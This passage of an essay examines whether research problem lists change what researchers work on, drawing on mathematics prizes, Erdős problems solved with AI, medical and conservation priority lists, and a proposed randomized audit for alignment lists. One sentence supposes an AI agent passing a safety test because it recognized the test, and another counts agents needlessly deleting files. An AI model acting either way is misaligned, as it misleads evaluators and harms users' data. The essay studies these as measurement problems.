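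Thurston's earlier work on foliations had the opposite effect. A foliation fills a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. Thurston published his first paper on foliations in 1972 and three more, with a series of breakthroughs, two years later, according to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020). Within a couple of years, "a dramatic evacuation of the field" began, Thurston recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

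According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston didn't think research on foliations was exhausted, and he believed that a whole group of mathematicians had misunderstood its state. His 1976 paper had supposedly completed the subject, but its introduction called for more work, especially with methods that made foliations easier to picture. Decades later, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that a 1965 theorem about three dimensions has no counterpart in higher ones, so the few people who stayed in the field were evidently right that there was more to find.

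Thurston's is only one account, and he gives no figures for how many people left. But it fits the evidence that outsiders in the life sciences hesitate to compete with a star. It also fits Zollman's warning about news that reaches everyone too quickly, since the news about foliations was partly wrong. In Kosoy's account, people gave up on agent foundations because MIRI declared defeat, not because a leading figure was doing so well, as happened in foliations.

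Thurston blamed his own writing too, because his papers proved results without passing on enough of the understanding behind them. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures and notes that taught others how he thought. These lectures and notes probably did at least as much to bring people into the field as his 24 questions.

### A million dollars for each problem

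In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation in the United States, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Jaffe, then the institute's president, describes in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* how he and three advisers chose them. The original plan was to collect 50 problems for a book, but Wiles, one of the advisers, worried that an open process would lead to "mathematical politics". So the four mostly chose among themselves, by telephone, and consulted trusted colleagues. Jaffe concedes that a different board would undoubtedly have chosen a different list.

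The fixed sum was a late addition. The institute had planned to build up a prize fund over time, so the first solution might have earned only a modest amount. Then a publisher offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, another problem about primes, to promote a book. Jaffe worried that the offer would take attention away from the institute's announcement.

The money attracted amateurs. In less than a year, the institute received more than 600 letters, emails and manuscripts from people who claimed they could solve one or more of the problems. The editor of one number theory journal said he was at times getting almost more "crank stuff" than legitimate work.

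It is much less clear that professionals responded. Jaffe claimed in 2006 that the challenge had a "resounding impact" on the number of papers, courses and conferences about fundamental questions. Vershik (2007), in *What Is Good for Mathematics?*, claimed that the number of people working on the Poincaré conjecture, and probably on the other six problems, had not increased. Neither gives counts. Vershik does have one strong example in Perelman, who started work on the Poincaré conjecture long before the prize existed and later turned the money down.

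A rough calculation supports Vershik. A mathematician with a 1% chance of solving one of the problems in ten years can expect about $1,000 a year from the prize, far too little to make up for ten years without other results. Fame could matter more, but the seven problems were already famous. To test whether the prizes drew more work to the problems, someone could count the papers and new authors on each one before and after 2000, and compare them with those for equally well-known problems that the institute left out.

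The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, emphasize the value of working on the hardest ones, and recognize historic achievements. Recruiting specialists may therefore not have been the main aim.

By then, AI had changed the status of the list. The table follows MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, which distinguishes the problems mathematicians have solved from those the institute has officially recognized as solved.

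| Problem | Mathematical position in late November 2026 | Institute's status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Proved by Perelman in 2002–2003 | Solved |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude | Active |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Proposed solution from an OpenAI system in September 2026 | Active |
| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | AI-generated construction for the existence half; mass gap open | Unsolved |
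| P versus NP | Open | Unsolved |
| Hodge conjecture | Open | Unsolved |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open | Unsolved |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that its system proved that a flow governed by these equations can develop a singularity (a point where the equations break down) in finite time. OpenAI also published a computer-checked version of the proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours. OpenAI can hardly have chosen the problem for the prize money, since it spent millions of dollars on computing, more than the prize was worth, and said it wouldn't claim the prize.

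### The Erdős website

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering a prize of $10 to several thousand dollars. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how these questions became one of the main tests of AI in mathematics.

Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, started a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems were still open. He began with a couple of hundred problems. When Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site marked 111 more problems as solved, although people had solved some of them years earlier. Bloom then added a comment section, which attracted amateurs as well as Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

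At first, AI systems were useful mainly for finding lost solutions. Between October 2025 and early 2026, they helped move about 100 problems to solved status, mostly through literature searches, according to Scientific American. The monthly rate was several times what the site had seen before. On Christmas morning, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced a first success, but they learned hours later that Erdős had resolved that problem himself in 1977. In January they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others.

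In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this famous problem before. Mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that by October 17, 2026, the site had 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 open. The resolved share had risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot in that record. Just over half of the resolved problems, 313, had solutions written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The counts don't show how many solutions came from AI.

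Problem lists also give very different problems equal weight. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the Erdős problems website made them better known, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known methods. So Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. He acknowledges that the selection reflects his tastes, and seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

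### Do machines follow lists more closely than people?

AI developers have run their models on whole lists of problems, which few mathematicians would attempt. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to evaluate 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In September, after rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, OpenAI ran its model on all six that remained, though one of its researchers said they hadn't expected it to solve any.

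A mathematician can spend months on a problem without solving it and so needs a reason to choose it over others, while an AI developer can try hundreds of problems for a few hundred dollars each and needs a fixed set to compare models on. Bloom's site was convenient for developers because it collected the problems in one place. It also covered number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), where language models have done better than in most other areas.

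A problem's form, as well as its presence on the list, affected whether AI systems attempted it. In another project, Google DeepMind ran an agent only on the 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers had already written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this selection depended on what the volunteers had formalized, not on which problems were most interesting. Writing a formal statement of a problem was therefore enough to get Google DeepMind to attempt it.

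The agent resolved only nine of the 353 statements, so if each attempt cost $300, each success cost about $12,000. A database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* put the success rate of AI attempts at only 1–2%. Tao warned that successes spread widely while failures rarely get published. People's failures rarely get published either, and some mathematicians may have quietly tried dozens of Bloom's problems, so nobody can say exactly how much more closely machines follow lists than people do.

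People also still choose which problems to attempt. Bloom was surprised that most of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and students, not companies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been interested in the hypothesis since he was a student and guided Claude's search for a proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Alpöge had worked on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes for nearly a year, and that OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes only after it received information about their work. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen any of that work before it became public.

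AI has already made Erdős problems less attractive to some experts. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of them, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta. His decision resembles mathematicians' departure from foliation theory when William Thurston was rapidly solving its problems. But AI has also made the list more accessible to people with less training. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, says the Erdős problems website changed his life, and he uses AI to do more mathematics than before.

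### Making an alignment problem checkable

The Riemann hypothesis meant the same thing in 2026 as when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. Nanda's list of interpretability problems was out of date after 19 months, partly because it focused on the models and methods of its time. A listed problem in alignment can disappear when developers change how they build AI, even if nobody has solved it.

Checking is also much easier in mathematics, though people still have to work to understand a proof after it has been checked. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper to explain it, and the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a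 two-year wait before it will consider awarding a prize.

A computer can't check whether a formal statement captures the question people meant to ask. Google DeepMind's agent resolved nine formal statements covering seven Erdős problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of the problems. One problem used the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

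Writing an alignment problem in this form would be harder. Take the first of the "Concrete Problems", how to make a robot do its job without harmful side effects such as breaking a vase. A checkable version would need a precise set of simulated rooms, a list G of other goals that people might later have, and a numerical standard. For instance, the robot could have to satisfy two conditions:

reward ≥ 0.8 × the best possible reward

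Qᵢ(after the task) ≥ 0.95 × Qᵢ(after doing nothing), for every goal i in G

Here Qᵢ measures how well the robot could still achieve goal i, as in Turner's method. The challenge would be to find a training method that meets both conditions in every room without knowing what is in G, or to prove that no such method exists. Either answer could be written in Lean.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for cleaning a room by a short route that breaks the vase, 9 for cleaning it by a detour, and nothing for standing still. If the only goal in G is to put flowers in the vase, only the detour passes, because the short route fails the second condition and standing still fails the first. But if G also includes photographing the dirty footprints on the floor, cleaning the room by either route makes that impossible, so nothing the robot can do passes. An AI system could then prove within minutes that no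 training method works, but the proof wouldn't show anyone how to protect vases.

The problem's author would have to exclude goals like the footprints. But deciding which side effects people would mind is a large part of the original problem, so much of the difficulty would move from solving the problem to wording it. Mathematicians face a milder version of this difficulty. The Clay problem allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one, so the proof doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without such a force. That remaining question is still precise, whereas alignment researchers who disagree about which goals belong in G may have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

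The simulated rooms would leave out other things. A proof about them would stay true, but it might have little bearing on an AI agent that sends emails and edits files for a company. Researchers could instead test real agents on a fixed set of office tasks and count the files they needlessly delete. This test would be closer to the actual danger but would measure only the agents available at the time. A later model might pass because its developers had trained it on similar tasks, or because it recognized the test.

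Some problems allow a compromise. ARC, for example, offered a prize for proposals that forced its staff to find a new counterexample. This kept the original question intact, but experts had to read every entry, so a company couldn't run thousands of agents on it overnight and know which had succeeded.

If AI developers work through alignment lists as they did the Erdős problems, the items with formal statements will probably get most of the attempts. People already have reasons to avoid problems whose solutions are hard to recognize, and this would add to the neglect. Authors who want work on a neglected problem would then have a strong reason to write a checkable version, even if it covered only part of the original. They would also need to say which part it left out, so that a quick solution to the formal version didn't make the whole problem look solved.

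## Conservation and medicine: fields that checked their lists

Mathematicians can count how many problems on a list they have solved. Questions in conservation and medicine rarely get such clear answers, so researchers in those fields have revisited their lists and counted studies or grants instead. Anyone checking the influence of an alignment list would probably have to do the same.

### One hundred questions about biodiversity

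*One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity* (Sutherland, Adams and colleagues, 2009) began with 2,291 questions from 761 people. Representatives of conservation organizations, along with 12 academics, had collected them through workshops, emails and discussions. An email vote produced a shortlist, and participants in a two-day workshop settled on the final 100, mostly by rewording and combining questions. Sutherland and colleagues hoped the list would give researchers new directions and help funders decide where to spend money.

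In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) estimated how much research each question had received. They searched a database for review articles, which summarize earlier studies, published since 2009 and used titles and abstracts to judge which ones addressed each question. Topics with many reviews also had many original papers. The average question had an estimated 53 relevant reviews. The researchers also asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to each rate ten randomly chosen questions by how much an answer would help biodiversity worldwide.

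Questions about climate change and the oceans had high ratings and many reviews. Questions about rivers and lakes were among the highest rated but had few reviews. Three of the five questions with the fewest reviews asked whether conservation measures work. Jucker and colleagues called 21 of the 100 questions "knowledge gaps" because they had above-average ratings and below-average numbers of reviews. If ratings and reviews were unrelated, about 25 questions would fall into this group, so researchers had favored the questions people considered important, but only slightly.

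Even this weak link could run in either direction. Respondents gave higher ratings to topics they knew well, so a topic may seem important because many people have studied it. Jucker and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out.

They don't credit the list with the research that followed, and their results wouldn't support that claim. They counted reviews only from 2009 on, and only for questions on the list. Climate change was a growing subject anyway. Estimating the list's effect would require knowing how quickly research on each question was growing before 2009, and what happened to similar questions that were left out of the final 100.

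The list's citations offer a little more evidence. Jucker and colleagues found that 70 of the 229 papers that had cited it by July 2016 did so to justify research on a particular topic. Another 104 cited it to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity is important, and 32 were compiling their own priority lists. If the same proportions held for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", fewer than a third of the thousands of papers citing it would have done so to justify their topic. Some of those researchers would have chosen the topic first and looked for a citation afterwards.

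### Asking patients

The James Lind Alliance, a British nonprofit founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research priorities together. One reason for founding it was a study of knee osteoarthritis published in 2000. The study found that most published treatment research tested drugs, but patients and clinicians wanted more research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease.

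Each of the alliance's partnerships usually covers one condition or type of care. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes the process. The partnership first runs an open survey asking people what they want research to answer. An information specialist usually merges similar questions and checks them against recent systematic reviews, which gather all the reliable studies on a topic. Questions that research has already answered come off the list. A public vote then reduces the rest to 30 or fewer.

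At a final workshop, patients, carers and clinicians rank these questions in small groups, with neutral facilitators to stop anyone from dominating. The groups change members at least once, and each round starts from the combined ranking from the previous one. After up to three rounds, everyone agrees on a top ten. Partnerships have to find their own funding, and it can't come from companies, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

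Crowe and colleagues took the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions such as asthma, schizophrenia and eczema. They compared the treatments mentioned there with those in a random sample of 1,682 trials that recruited patients in the United Kingdom. The table uses the figures from a correction they published later that year.

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
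|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies have an obvious reason to test drugs, but drugs' share of non-commercial trials was also twice their share of the priorities. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers. They quote a leading lung specialist as saying that breathing exercises for asthma would never have emerged as a popular topic without the partnership. A funder later paid for a trial of the exercises. Drug trials are also simpler to design and interpret than trials of, say, psychological therapy. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about alignment research.

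The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Crowe and colleagues put a priority under "other" when it named no treatment, even if the answer could turn out to be a drug, as with a question about how to reduce weight gain in schizophrenia. The comparison also doesn't test whether the lists had any effect, because most of these researchers chose their trials before they could have read the relevant list. The trials were registered between 2003 and 2012, and the partnerships finished between 2007 and 2013.

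### From a top ten to a grant

Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, a dissertation summary, followed 525 questions from the alliance's top-ten lists. Funded research was under way or complete for 17% of them, an average of fewer than two per list. The figure rose to 45% on a broader measure that also counted steps such as a funder's brief inviting proposals.

Questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they ranked near the top of a list, or if they specified the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome to measure. People reading Nanda's list of interpretability problems likewise preferred the clearly defined ones. But the funding results don't show how many of the questions would have been funded without a list. Patients may also have ranked a question highly for the same reasons that funders liked it.

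The best before-and-after evidence comes from palliative care, where a partnership published its top ten questions, chosen from a list of 83, in January 2015. Marie Curie's *Does current palliative and end of life care research match the priorities* (2017) looked at British research grants active in 2014. Two staff members at Marie Curie, a charity that provides and studies end-of-life care, independently matched the grants to all 83 questions.

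The partnership's first priority, how to provide care outside working hours, ranked ninth of the ten for funding in 2014, with about £517,000. Its sixth priority, care for people with diseases other than cancer, received the most, with £4.3 million. Much of that money went to dementia, probably because of a government campaign that began in 2012. Someone who looked only at later grants might have credited the list with the dementia research.

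Marie Curie then included the top ten in its calls for proposals from 2015 to 2019. In *What evidence is needed for better end of life experiences* (2023), Best and Crooks report that the charity gave more than £1 million to seven projects on care outside working hours. In 2014 it had spent about £19,000 on that topic, so its average annual spending rose roughly tenfold. The figures come from different records, but a difference that large is good evidence that the list changed what Marie Curie funded.

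The wider field changed less clearly. When Best and Crooks repeated the exercise for grants since 2015, advance care planning had risen from fifth to first, and diseases other than cancer came second. According to a later summary of their results, care outside working hours ranked ninth of 11 questions, which were the top ten and one they had added that narrowly missed the list. Care outside working hours had received money from Marie Curie because it was the first priority, but it was still not one of the better-funded questions overall.

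Total funding for the field also grew, but it had been growing before the list. End-of-life care received 0.08% of British health research funding in 2004–05 and 0.16% in 2014, though some of the increase came from adding more charities to the data. By 2022 its share had reached 0.23%, according to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (2026). These figures don't suggest that growth suddenly sped up after the list.

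A call for proposals on a question doesn't always lead to a funded study. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main government funder, issued calls on two of the 83 questions. The call on breathlessness led to a trial, but the call on respiratory secretions near death led to no funded study. By 2023, Best and Crooks had found partial answers to 20 of the 83 questions and a full answer to none.

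A broad question can make a list look more successful than it was. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) matched 452 grants to 23 priorities from a partnership on children's cancer. The first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, fitted 365 of them. Every grant fitted at least one priority, but that could have happened even if nobody had read the list, so this count alone does not show whether the list changed research.

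Five of the narrower questions received no funding, including how to improve hospital stays with things like decent food, toys and open visiting. Children had ranked that question first. About three-quarters of the grants were for laboratory work and other research before trials in patients, which can do little to answer a question about hospital food. The same could happen if an alignment funder asked for research on how people become dependent on chatbots but mostly received proposals from teams who train and test models.

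Lists seem to predict research well when the people who write them also do the research. In 2015, a network of hospital researchers in Britain and Ireland published research priorities for children's emergency medicine, based on surveys of its members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of them. Similarly, MIRI's 2014 agenda mostly described what its own staff went on to study. The network acknowledges that its members may have favored their existing research interests and that patients and families had no say in the priorities.

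### A list with $450 million behind it

The Gates Foundation funded a much more expensive program, Grand Challenges in Global Health. In 2003 Bill Gates announced $200 million for research on the biggest problems in global health, and the sum later grew to $450 million, according to *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016). The organizers chose 14 challenges and invited scientists to propose projects. Examples include making vaccines that need no refrigeration and finding a genetic way to reduce populations of disease-carrying insects (NextBillion, *A new challenge*, 2014).

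Scientists sent in about 1,600 proposals and the foundation funded 43, Deccan Herald reported. The average award was more than $10 million, so the list came with enough money to change what people worked on.

After five years, Gates gave Grand Challenges an A for drawing attention to ways that science might save lives, KFF Health News reported. But he had expected some projects to be saving lives already, and now thought it would take about ten more years. At the tenth anniversary, he repeatedly called himself naive about how long the process would take. By then the foundation had spent $1 billion on the program, and no project had made a significant contribution to saving lives or improving health in poor countries, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’*.

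Saving lives is much harder than changing what scientists study. A vaccine project could have drawn a whole laboratory into a new subject and still be years away from helping a patient. Comparing the 43 funded teams with the scientists who submitted the other 1,550 or so proposals would have shown whether the money changed what the funded teams studied. An alignment funder would need this kind of comparison even more, because nobody can count the disasters its grants prevented.

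The foundation later switched to smaller grants for more researchers, with extra money for ideas that looked promising. Devex reports that the foundation's earlier large commitments had limited its ability to change course. The same limit would be a serious problem in alignment, where researchers' views of sparse autoencoders changed at least twice in four years.

### Who votes and who checks

Researchers wrote the alignment lists whose histories are best known, and outsiders did not vote on them. Outsiders can notice questions that experts overlook, as patients did with breathing exercises. People who use AI systems could notice overlooked questions about emotional reliance on chatbots or mistakes in medical advice. They would be less able to judge research on how an advanced AI might deceive its developers, since they have no experience of such deception. The conservation survey suggests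 they would also give lower ratings to problems they had never heard of.

One solution would be for the public to rank the harms it most wants to avoid, and for researchers to choose technical problems relevant to them. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give harms that nobody has experienced, and a vote would reveal disagreement about this without resolving it.

Medicine has another advantage that alignment could copy more easily. Before the public vote, a James Lind partnership checks that each question is still unanswered. People who write alignment lists could do the same and record how much work already exists on each problem. Amodei and colleagues described earlier research in "Concrete Problems", but later readers can't use that description to measure how much the work has grown.

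Medicine is less consistent about what happens after a list is published. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) found few studies of how partnerships plan for this stage, and interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. According to a summary from Oxford BRC, which funded the study, partnerships vary considerably in how much they influence research. In alignment, Nanda's list at least has a public tracker, although the tracker doesn't record unlisted problems.

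### How to audit an alignment list

An audit should begin before the list is published. Suppose a group of researchers has 60 problems it would be willing to recommend. It writes a short definition of each, including what kind of work would qualify. As a baseline, it counts the papers, preprints and active projects on each problem over the previous three years. The group also records what its own members are working on, so that the audit can leave out projects they had already planned.

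The group then publishes 30 of the problems, chosen at random, and holds back the rest. Experts may list problems that are about to become popular anyway, a possibility that Jin and colleagues couldn't rule out by matching prizewinning topics with others. Because the choice is random, if research grows faster on the published problems than on those held back, the published list is probably the reason.

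Suppose the average number of papers a year per problem rises from two to six for the published problems and from two to five for the others. The list would seem to have added four papers per problem in a simple before-and-after count, but only one when the two groups are compared. With 30 problems in each group, the totals would be 180 and 150 papers, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 30. Counting two years of papers would give a clearer answer, but papers often come in bursts, so researchers might need to study several lists.

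Many researchers would object to hiding good problems, especially if they think advanced AI is close. The group could hold back the second half of the problems for just a year and compare the two halves during that time. Few newcomers would have finished a paper by then, so the audit would have to count new projects, fellowship applications or grant proposals.

The best available comparison for an existing list is the set of problems that nearly made it. In medicine, Marie Curie matched the 2014 grants to all 83 palliative care questions, but the later exercise covered only the top 11. Extending it to the other 17 questions on the final shortlist of 28 could show whether making the top ten brought a question more money. Anyone writing an alignment list could allow the same comparison by saving the draft problems they reject.

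The people who match papers to problems shouldn't know which problems were on the list. Otherwise they may count doubtful matches in the list's favor, particularly if they helped write it. Someone else should rewrite all 60 problems in the same style and remove any mention of the list from the papers. Two people should then code each paper independently. Bish and colleagues had a second person check a fifth of the grants in their study, and the two coders agreed on 88% of those. A language model could do the first pass more cheaply, but its training data may have included the published list.

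The audit also has to check for researchers who only switched problems. If the list draws ten researchers from the held-back problems to the published ones, the gap between the two groups grows by 20, even though no more people are working on the 60 problems than before. Asking researchers about their earlier plans would help separate newcomers from people who switched.

Finally, the group should announce in advance when it will count and what result it would consider a success. It could count new projects first, then papers after three years, to allow time for publication. The audit should keep any problems that look outdated by then, as many of Nanda's did after 19 months, because removing them would make the list look more influential than it was.
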